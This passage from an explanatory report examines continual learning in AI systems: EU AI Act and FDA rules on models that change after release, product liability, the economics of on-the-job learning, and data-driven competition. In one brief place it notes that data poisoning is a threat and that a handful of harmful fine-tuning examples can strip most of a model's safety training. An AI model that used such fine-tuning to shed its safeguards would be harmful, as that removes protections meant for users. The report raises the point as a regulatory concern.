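The AI Act covers much more than medical devices. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring and credit scoring as well as AI in many products that EU law already regulates.

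Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which the preamble explains as a capacity for self-learning that lets the system change while in use. Because of the word "may", a model that doesn't learn after release also counts as an AI system. Learning while in use does not by itself make a system high-risk.

Article 15 also requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Providers are the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. Suppose a hospital's software recommends scans mainly for older patients. Doctors then find more disease among older patients, partly because they scan fewer young ones. If the software learns from these diagnoses, it may recommend even fewer scans for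 the young. The provider could reduce this bias by also training the software on results from a random sample of patients it would not have selected.

The same article requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life and to have suitable protection against data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data. The protection requirement therefore covers manipulation like the fake clicks described in the first section.

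Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. For many uses, including hiring, the provider carries out this check itself, but medical AI that falls under the high-risk rules generally needs an independent body to do it. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

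Article 43 makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed this description must be. The paper calls the FDA's plan the most developed model for providers to follow. Medical AI also has to comply with EU device law, whose rules on changes don't match the AI Act's definition of a substantial change.

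### The dates on which duties begin

The AI Act took effect in stages. The definition of an AI system and bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. Duties for providers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Some transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to an AI system, began in August 2026.

The high-risk requirements were also due to begin in August 2026 for many systems, but an amending law postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement includes the Article 15 duty on feedback loops. The exception in Article 43 will have little practical effect until the requirements apply, because the assessments test compliance with them.

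### Modified general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks to the public.

Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model generally remains the same model when its original provider continues to train it, and the provider's duties continue throughout the model's life. As a rough rule, a different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. That company's duties then cover only the modification.

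A company that fine-tuned all the weights of a model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to train it on about 5 trillion more tokens to reach this threshold. Most companies that adapt a model to their own customers will stay far below it.

Computation is also a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, ten harmful examples were enough to remove most of a model's safety training. A company could do the same without becoming a provider of the model under the Commission's rule, though it might still have duties if it used the model in a high-risk system.

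### Learning that nobody can list in advance

If a hospital's AI assistant learns from everything nurses and doctors tell it, nobody can list at the time of sale what it will learn. It might pick up local abbreviations, a surgeon's preferences, a faster way to order tests and an incorrect belief about a drug.

The US rules are restrictive for such a product. The FDA wants planned changes to be specific and testable, and "the assistant will learn from its users" doesn't meet either requirement. The EU text is less restrictive, because it mentions predetermined changes to a system "and its performance" without requiring a particular level of detail. A provider might try to define limits instead of individual changes. For a sepsis alarm, it could let the alarm threshold move between a 5% and a 15% risk, provided that sensitivity stayed above 90% on a fixed set of cases. The FDA's guardrails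 could serve the same purpose.

Limits like these work for a device with one task and a few measures of success. A general assistant could stay within every limit and still learn something dangerous that nobody had thought to measure. Under the EU definition, unforeseen learning counts as a substantial modification only if it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. The provider would therefore have to notice the effect first, and if the system changes every day, there might be no obvious time to check.

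This difficulty remains even when a model's weights are frozen. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA recognises that devices built on generative AI, which produces text or images, can also evolve through changes to their prompts, guardrails and the way they retrieve information. An assistant that keeps notes could therefore change its medical advice without any retraining.

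The FDA (2026) asked for comments on such devices in August. In its discussion paper, the agency considers evaluating them much as hospitals evaluate and credential doctors. The comparison is apt because nobody lists in advance what a doctor will learn on the job. The agency also considers accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, but its current monitoring tools are weak. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that is not a reportable event. The Congressional Research Service believes that the agency has not yet authorised any device based on generative AI.

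### The dispute over useful adaptation

Critics argue that the rules discourage manufacturers from updating medical AI when it ought to adapt. As patients, equipment and clinical practice change, a model that stays the same gradually becomes less accurate. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* reports that the paperwork and cost of a new assessment often lead manufacturers in Europe to sell static models. A proposed reform of EU device law would introduce change plans, but these would cover only changes that a manufacturer can anticipate, and the article says that anticipating changes is often impossible for innovative devices.

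Patients may also lose the benefits of local learning. In a webinar on its 2023 draft guidance, the FDA argued that devices could adapt to local conditions under a plan. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents manufacturers, but its warning covers rules that are too loose as well as too strict.

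The case for the rules is that doctors and patients may not notice when a device gets worse. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* notes that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. A doctor who has learnt when to trust a device may not notice that it has started to miss a certain kind of tumour. Patients cannot judge the device at all, and the harm may appear only years later. Cursor's argument that users report faults is therefore much weaker in medicine than in programming.

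*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers at Washington University School of Medicine and elsewhere called the low use of change plans a "missed opportunity". The plans are optional and already allow retraining, so the rules alone can't explain why so few companies use them, and the low number doesn't settle the dispute. Morgan Lewis points out that a plan takes more work at the start than an ordinary submission. Some companies may also lack the confirmed diagnoses needed for retraining, or prefer to sell a new version.

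The evidence suggests that planned updates, tested before release, can give patients much of the benefit of learning. Hospital populations usually change over months or years, so a medical device needs hourly updates less than an advertising system does. The rules are a bigger drawback for personal assistants and other products whose main value is adapting to one place or person.

### Liability for learnt behaviour

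Approval rules determine whether a company may sell a changed product. If the product injures someone, liability law determines who pays.

Suppose a hospital uses a sepsis alarm that learns from how staff respond to it. Nurses often dismiss alarms for one group of patients, so the device learns not to sound for that group, and a patient dies. The manufacturer could say that the device worked properly when it left the factory and learnt the fault at the hospital.

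The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes that defence much harder. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In deciding whether a product was defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release.

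Manufacturers can still generally avoid liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. But this defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, which includes changes it makes, authorises or consents to. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

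In the example, the manufacturer would probably have to compensate the patient's family because it built the learning feature. The nurses' part in the training would not reduce the family's claim against the manufacturer. The manufacturer might recover some of the money from the hospital under national law, and the family might also be able to sue the hospital for negligence.

If the hospital retrains the alarm without the manufacturer's consent, and this substantially modifies the product, the directive treats the hospital as the manufacturer once it puts the alarm back into service. Similarly, under the AI Act, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

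A defect is hard to prove because the version that gave no warning may no longer exist by the time of the trial. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and they presume the product was defective if it doesn't. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep checkpoints and training logs.

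Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data. A company whose coding assistant has learnt to write insecure code, or a driver who paid too much because of pricing software, would have to rely on contracts, competition law or other national rules instead. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

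In the US, product liability is mainly state law. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval by the FDA blocks many state claims about a device's safety. Its earlier decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) generally leaves such claims open for devices that went through 510(k), as most AI devices did. It is less clear how courts would treat an injury caused by an automatic update to a device with premarket approval, if the FDA had authorised the plan for updates but had not reviewed the updated version.

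## The economic value of learning on the job

Approval rules and liability give companies reasons to stop a product from learning after release. How much they lose by doing so depends on how valuable learning on the job is. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in June that even very capable models will replace relatively few workers unless they can learn on the job, and that models with this ability could learn every job in the economy at once.

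### Why a capable model can be a poor employee

Patel spent perhaps a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. These short, text-only tasks should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. The model might have started out better than an average person, but his human editors kept noticing small things about his taste and his audience, and became extremely good. He concludes that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and get more efficient with practice.

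Patel considers written instructions a poor substitute for practice. He compares them to a saxophone teacher sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. He argues that no set of notes would let a beginner play Charlie Parker. Models do learn within a session, and their suggestions for an essay improved after Patel rewrote a few bad paragraphs. But they lose what they learned when the session ends, and a summary saves only part of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid an improvement it had worked out with him because the summary left out the reason for it.

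Patel therefore estimates that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped completely. He was responding to Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken, who had said that even then, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel agrees that models would take over many tasks, but he does not think they could work as employees. A loss close to 25% would still be an enormous change.

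Patel also argues that once models can learn on the job, copies of a model could combine their experience, which people cannot do. One AI would then in effect be learning every job. He thinks it might quickly become a superintelligence, far more capable than any person, without any better algorithms. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human does.

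### Can frozen models do the work anyway?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on the Big Technology Podcast in July 2025. He said that ten million Nobel prize winners who could not absorb any new information would still make many breakthroughs in biology. His argument is strongest for problems that depend on general knowledge. The laureates would still have to ask Patel what his audience likes, because no textbook covers it.

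Amodei also expects longer context windows to fill many of the gaps. He sees no reason in principle why a window could not hold 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. An agent that reads and writes 50,000 tokens an hour would fill a million-token window in 20 hours. Six months of full-time work would come to about 50 million tokens, which a 100-million-word window could hold. However, current models often get worse at using their context long before it is full.

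He added that continual learning may be "not as difficult as it seems". Reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, but developers then made rapid progress on it with reinforcement learning. He mentioned "maybe some evidence" that continual learning would see similar progress, but did not describe it.

Others doubt that learning on the job needs a special solution. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who expects simply scaling up current systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who answered Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, believes that models stuck at roughly their current level would still transform the economy.

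Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented under Patel's essay that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he considers these differences of degree. He thinks that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that nobody had made this an easy product feature.

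Greenblatt also argued that models usually fail for reasons other than an inability to learn on the job. In mid-2025, coding agents could not match an engineer who had three hours for a task, typically because they got confused or acted badly. This objection weakens as models improve, because once agents rarely get confused, a larger share of their failures will come from not knowing how a particular company works.

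Patel and Amodei returned to the subject in early 2026, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel said that slow adoption cannot explain why companies still use AI so little. Employers pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages, even though hiring is slow and risky. He argued that an AI system as useful as a person should be easier to take on, because it could read a company's messages in minutes and the company could copy one that had already proved itself. Amodei replied that large companies still need legal approval, security permissions and changes to old software, and that they were adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology.

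Patel and Amodei also drew different conclusions from AI companies' spending on practice environments, in which models rehearse using a web browser or a spreadsheet. Patel argued in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. In his view, the spending is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and human-level AI is not close if they won't. Amodei answers that the exercises are meant to teach general ability, as pre-training on varied text did. Both could be right, because a model with better general ability would still have to learn the habits of each workplace.

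### The forecasts in December 2026

Sholto Douglas, another Anthropic researcher, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. On the published evidence, this has not happened. The main chatbots keep notes about their users, and researchers have tested methods that change a model's weights during use, mostly on small models. If changes to stored notes also count as continual learning, as they do in *Continual Learning Exam*, the year brought real progress, but remembering a user's preferences is much less than what Patel's editors do.

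Patel's own December 2025 forecast looks better so far. He expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought human-level learning would take another five to ten years. He compared continual learning to in-context learning, which developers are still improving years after GPT-3. Because he expected the first version to be partial, he no longer thought the company that released it would pull far ahead of its competitors. Chatbot memory and Cursor's frequent updates are partial versions of continual learning, although the companies use other names for them.

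Commenting on the June essay, an author of the scenario *AI 2027* gave even odds of a solution by the end of 2028. He expected it to come sooner because AI systems would speed up AI research. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told people to expect "three or four or five" more big papers. Neither forecast can be judged yet.

Amodei's claim that frozen models would have a large economic effect has more support than his claim that the problem is easy. He told Patel that Anthropic's annual revenue had risen from $1 billion to between $9 billion and $10 billion during 2025. This revenue shows how much customers will pay for models that don't learn on the job, but not how many employees those models can replace. Patel's figure of 25% can't be checked, because it assumed progress would stop in mid-2025.

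### What 1,000 copies learn in a day

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each spend a day selling subscriptions, and each estimates how much a discount raises sales. If their errors were independent, the average would be as precise as an estimate from 1,000 days of experience. But their errors will be correlated, because the copies share the same weights and may all have encountered the same season, news and kinds of customer.

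Let n be the number of copies, σ² the variance of each estimate and ρ the correlation between any two. The variance of the average is

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

An average of m independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of days:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 copies and a correlation of only 0.01, m is 1,000/10.99, or about 91. The table shows other cases.

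| Correlation | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 days | 1,000 days | 1,000,000 days |
| 0.001 | 91 days | 500 days | 999 days |
| 0.01 | 50 days | 91 days | 100 days |
| 0.1 | 9 days | 10 days | 10 days |

The total can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.01 the last 999,000 copies add only nine days. But the first 1,000 still gain 91 days of experience in one day. A saleswoman's days resemble one another too. If they also had a correlation of 0.01, she would need 1,000 working days, or about four years, to learn as much about the discount. Correlation therefore limits the gain from adding copies, but they still learn faster than a person.

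How much a second day adds depends on why the errors are correlated. If the copies only shared that day's news and weather, conditions change the next day, and the 10,000 estimates from ten days are worth about 910 independent ones. If the copies share a flaw, such as misreading polite refusals as interest, they will repeat it every day, and the 10,000 estimates are worth only 99 independent ones.

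The formula describes the precision of one average, and estimating an average is only a small part of learning a job. If 1,000 copies each do a different job, pooling gives the model a day's experience of each, and the value depends on how much of what it learns in one job applies to the others. Having many copies also helps with rare events. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 working days, and faults are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 copies will encounter it on a given day. One good record of the fault may be enough for all the copies.

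Some lessons take time however many copies there are. A thousand copies editing videos can't learn in a day whether a new style will keep viewers for six months. The calculation also assumes that the copies can tell whether they did well, that their lessons can be merged without erasing older skills, and that their employers let them share those lessons. Greenblatt adds that if learning efficiently from few examples takes a lot of computation, the gains may not come quickly.

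### Savings in use so far

Measured gains are much smaller than Patel's argument might suggest, and some are more in speed than in quality. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) examined a system that answered questions about a Formula 1 database. In a fresh chat, the model sent the database four to six exploratory queries per question. A system that kept its earlier work needed only about one by late in the sequence, because it already had information on how the tables were organised, but its accuracy hardly improved. Leaving the whole transcript in the context window, the simplest way to keep the earlier work, became steadily more expensive as the transcript grew, while the number of queries stayed flat.

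A company therefore has to compare the savings with the cost of learning. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) adds up the cost of running an agent over T periods as

TC(T) = F + Σₜ (Mₜ + Gₜ + Oₜ + Nₜcₜ + Eₜ)

F is the cost of setting the agent up. In each period, M is staff time for maintenance and review, G is computation for training, O is fixed running costs, N is the number of tasks, c is the cost of serving each task, and E is the cost of failures not counted elsewhere. The paper suggests doing this calculation once for an agent with engineers maintaining the software around it, and again for the same agent with further training of the model. The comparison is fair only if both versions meet the same standard of work.

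Suppose training costs a company $20,000 at the start and $2,000 a month in retesting, and saves 5 cents per task. At 50,000 tasks a month, the company gains $500 a month after retesting and needs 40 months to recover the initial cost. By then it will probably have switched to another model. At 200,000 tasks a month, it recovers the initial cost in two and a half months. Training is most profitable where the same kinds of task and failure recur.

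*ESCROW* (2026) similarly separates two costs for agents that revise their written skills for company workflows. The company pays once to build a set of skills, then pays to use them on each case.

*SuSi-RAG* (2026) provides some evidence from daily factory work. It describes a maintenance assistant that ran on a Bosch production line for eight months and finds answers in a knowledge graph, a network of linked records of past faults. By April 2026 it had answered 10,664 questions. Users flagged 529 answers, and maintenance experts confirmed that 400 were wrong, or 3.75% of all answers. The plant's IT staff monitor which stations have no records in the graph and which questions match no past fault, and they use this to decide what to add next. So the assistant improves through use, but people still decide what it learns. The true error rate may be higher, since users flag only the mistakes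 they notice. The error rate also doesn't show how much repair time the assistant saved.

Another Bosch project did change a model's weights. The company could not always store old machine data for retraining, so Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, reconstructed old training data from the model itself and mixed them with the new data. They report large performance gains on predictive maintenance (forecasting when a machine will need attention). Estimating the savings would require knowing how many breakdowns the better forecasts prevented.

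### When learning from customers protects the leader

If a product improves with use, the company with the most customers might keep getting further ahead. Economists call this improvement data-enabled learning. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models competition between companies that learn this way. Data-enabled learning differs from the older idea of learning by doing, in which a factory's costs fall as it produces more. Hagiu and Wright point out in a 2020 working paper that learning from customers makes the product more valuable to them, can improve it separately for each customer, and can continue while they are using it.

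The model includes two kinds of learning. In across-user learning, a company pools customers' data to improve the product for everyone, as Cursor does with Composer. In within-user learning, the product improves for one customer through that customer's repeated use, as when an assistant keeps notes. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, draws each as a loop. Across-user learning improves the product, which attracts more customers, who provide more data. Within-user learning improves the product for one customer, who then uses it more.

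How much the leader gains from learning across users depends on how quickly extra data stop helping. Suppose a product's quality is n/(n + k), where n is the number of recorded sessions and k is the number at which quality reaches half its maximum. Suppose also that the leader always has ten times as many sessions as its competitor.

| Sessions needed for half the maximum quality | Leader has 10 million, competitor 1 million | Leader has 100 million, competitor 10 million |
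|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99% against 91% | 99.9% against 99% |
| 100 million | 9% against 1% | 50% against 9% |

In the first row, which might describe an assistant that answers common questions, growth nearly closes the gap. In the second, the product must handle many rare cases, and the gap widens from 8 to 41 percentage points. The formula is invented, but it shows why the same tenfold lead in data can be worth little in one market and a lot in another.

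Within-user learning can keep customers from switching even if a competitor's product is better. Suppose an assistant that knows a company well saves it 10 hours a week, while a new one would save 4 hours in its first week and an hour more each week until it reaches 12. If the company switches, it loses 21 hours over the first six weeks and doesn't recover them until week 18. The new supplier may have to offer a discount to cover this switching cost. If the company could transfer the old assistant's notes to the new one, it might avoid most of the loss, though Dong and colleagues' game experiments suggest that lessons from one model can work less well in another.

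A company signing a two-year contract also cares how good the product will become. If customers all expect the market leader to attract the most users and improve fastest, they may choose it even when a competitor's product is currently better, and so make the expectation come true.

Hagiu and Wright think executives often exaggerate these effects. Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge* quotes Hagiu as saying that the belief in an unbeatable advantage from customer data is "usually wrong". In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright discuss seven factors that determine whether the advantage lasts, and deny that new technology guarantees a lasting barrier to entry. They argue in *Data-enabled learning* that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in. For example, a well-trained coding model would still work if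 it had only one customer left, unlike a telephone, which is useless if nobody else has one.

The second article also warns that forcing leading companies to share data, or restricting its use to protect privacy, can leave customers worse off. A company that must share what it learns gains less from attracting customers, so it has less reason to offer low prices early on. Whether this outweighs the benefit of stronger competition later depends on the market.

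There is little direct evidence on whether usage data give AI companies a lasting advantage. Cursor has a lot of usage data, but the gains it reported from live training were mostly small, and it built Composer 2 on an open model that competitors could also use. Competitors without many users can also buy practice environments from the suppliers Patel describes. SpaceX paid a high price for Cursor, but it was also buying a product, a team and paying customers, so the price doesn't show how much the data alone were worth.

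### Who owns what the system learns?

When an experienced employee leaves, she usually takes her general skills with her, though not her employer's trade secrets. An AI system that has learnt from her corrections can stay with the employer. Suppose a channel's video editor corrects an AI editor for six months, until it can do half her work. The channel may have paid her well partly because nobody else knew its audience. If the channel keeps the notes or adapter containing her corrections, it can hire someone cheaper when she leaves, or threaten to replace her.

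The same technology could raise her pay if she owned the result. A freelance editor who kept her own adapter could work for more channels, and each would have to come to her for it. Employment contracts, however, generally give the employer the rights to work produced on the job. A contract could instead pay her separately for training the system, or limit how long the channel may use what it learnt from her. Without such terms, she has a reason to hold back her best corrections, and the system will learn less.

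Client companies face a similar problem with their suppliers. If a law firm spends a year correcting an assistant's draft contracts, the corrections show which terms the firm's clients will give up in a negotiation. If the supplier uses those corrections to train a shared model, competing firms could benefit from that knowledge, and details might leak. Janetzky and colleagues' method works because a model's weights can contain enough information to reconstruct earlier training data. Deleting the original files may therefore not remove what they contained, although this does not mean that a chatbot user could extract a client's contract by asking for it.

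If each client has a separate adapter or set of notes, the lessons stay apart and the supplier can delete them when the contract ends. But keeping them apart also prevents the pooling that Patel's larger forecast depends on. If 900 of the 1,000 copies in the sales example worked for clients that refused to share, the remaining 100 would still provide about 50 effective days instead of 91. However, the formula treats every day's experience as equally valuable, and the clients with the most valuable know-how have the most reason to refuse.
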